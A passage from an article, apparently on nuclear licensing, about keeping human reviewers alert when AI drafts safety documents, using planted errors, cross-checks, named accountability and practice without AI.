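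The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. A misspelt unit is much easier to find than a missing protection system or a limit that the draft presents as an operating value. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before releasing the document.

Stein also suggests tracking how often reviewers change what the AI wrote. This is harder to interpret, because reviewers may make fewer changes if they have stopped paying attention or if the tool has improved. Checking whether they still catch the planted errors can show which explanation is right.

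Checking the draft with a different tool can catch some errors. In the Idaho comparison, either of the newer models could have exposed the wrong leak rate, since both gave the right one. A conventional program that compares each number with its cited source might cost less and wouldn't rely on a language model's estimate of what is plausible. Neither check would find a mistake in the source itself.

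A named person should be responsible for each important judgement. In experiments Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable were less likely to follow bad automated advice or overlook what the automation had missed. Having to follow a procedure didn't have the same effect. A signature that covers one safety limit and the calculation behind it is therefore more useful than one that covers all of chapter 5. If the signature is to make the plant safer and not just give the company someone to blame, the reviewer also needs enough time and managers who accept a refusal to sign.

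Reviewers also need regular practice without AI. De Sousa Oliveira uses these tools in her own research, but she wants students who are new to the field to learn how the calculations work before they use the tools. The NRC has a similar problem as its most experienced staff leave. Carusone hopes that AI will let newer employees draw on decades of the agency's knowledge, but someone who has never reviewed a chapter unaided will struggle to tell when the tool is wrong. The agency could have some chapters reviewed twice, once with AI and once by people who haven't seen its output. This would give new staff practice and show the NRC which errors the assisted review had missed.
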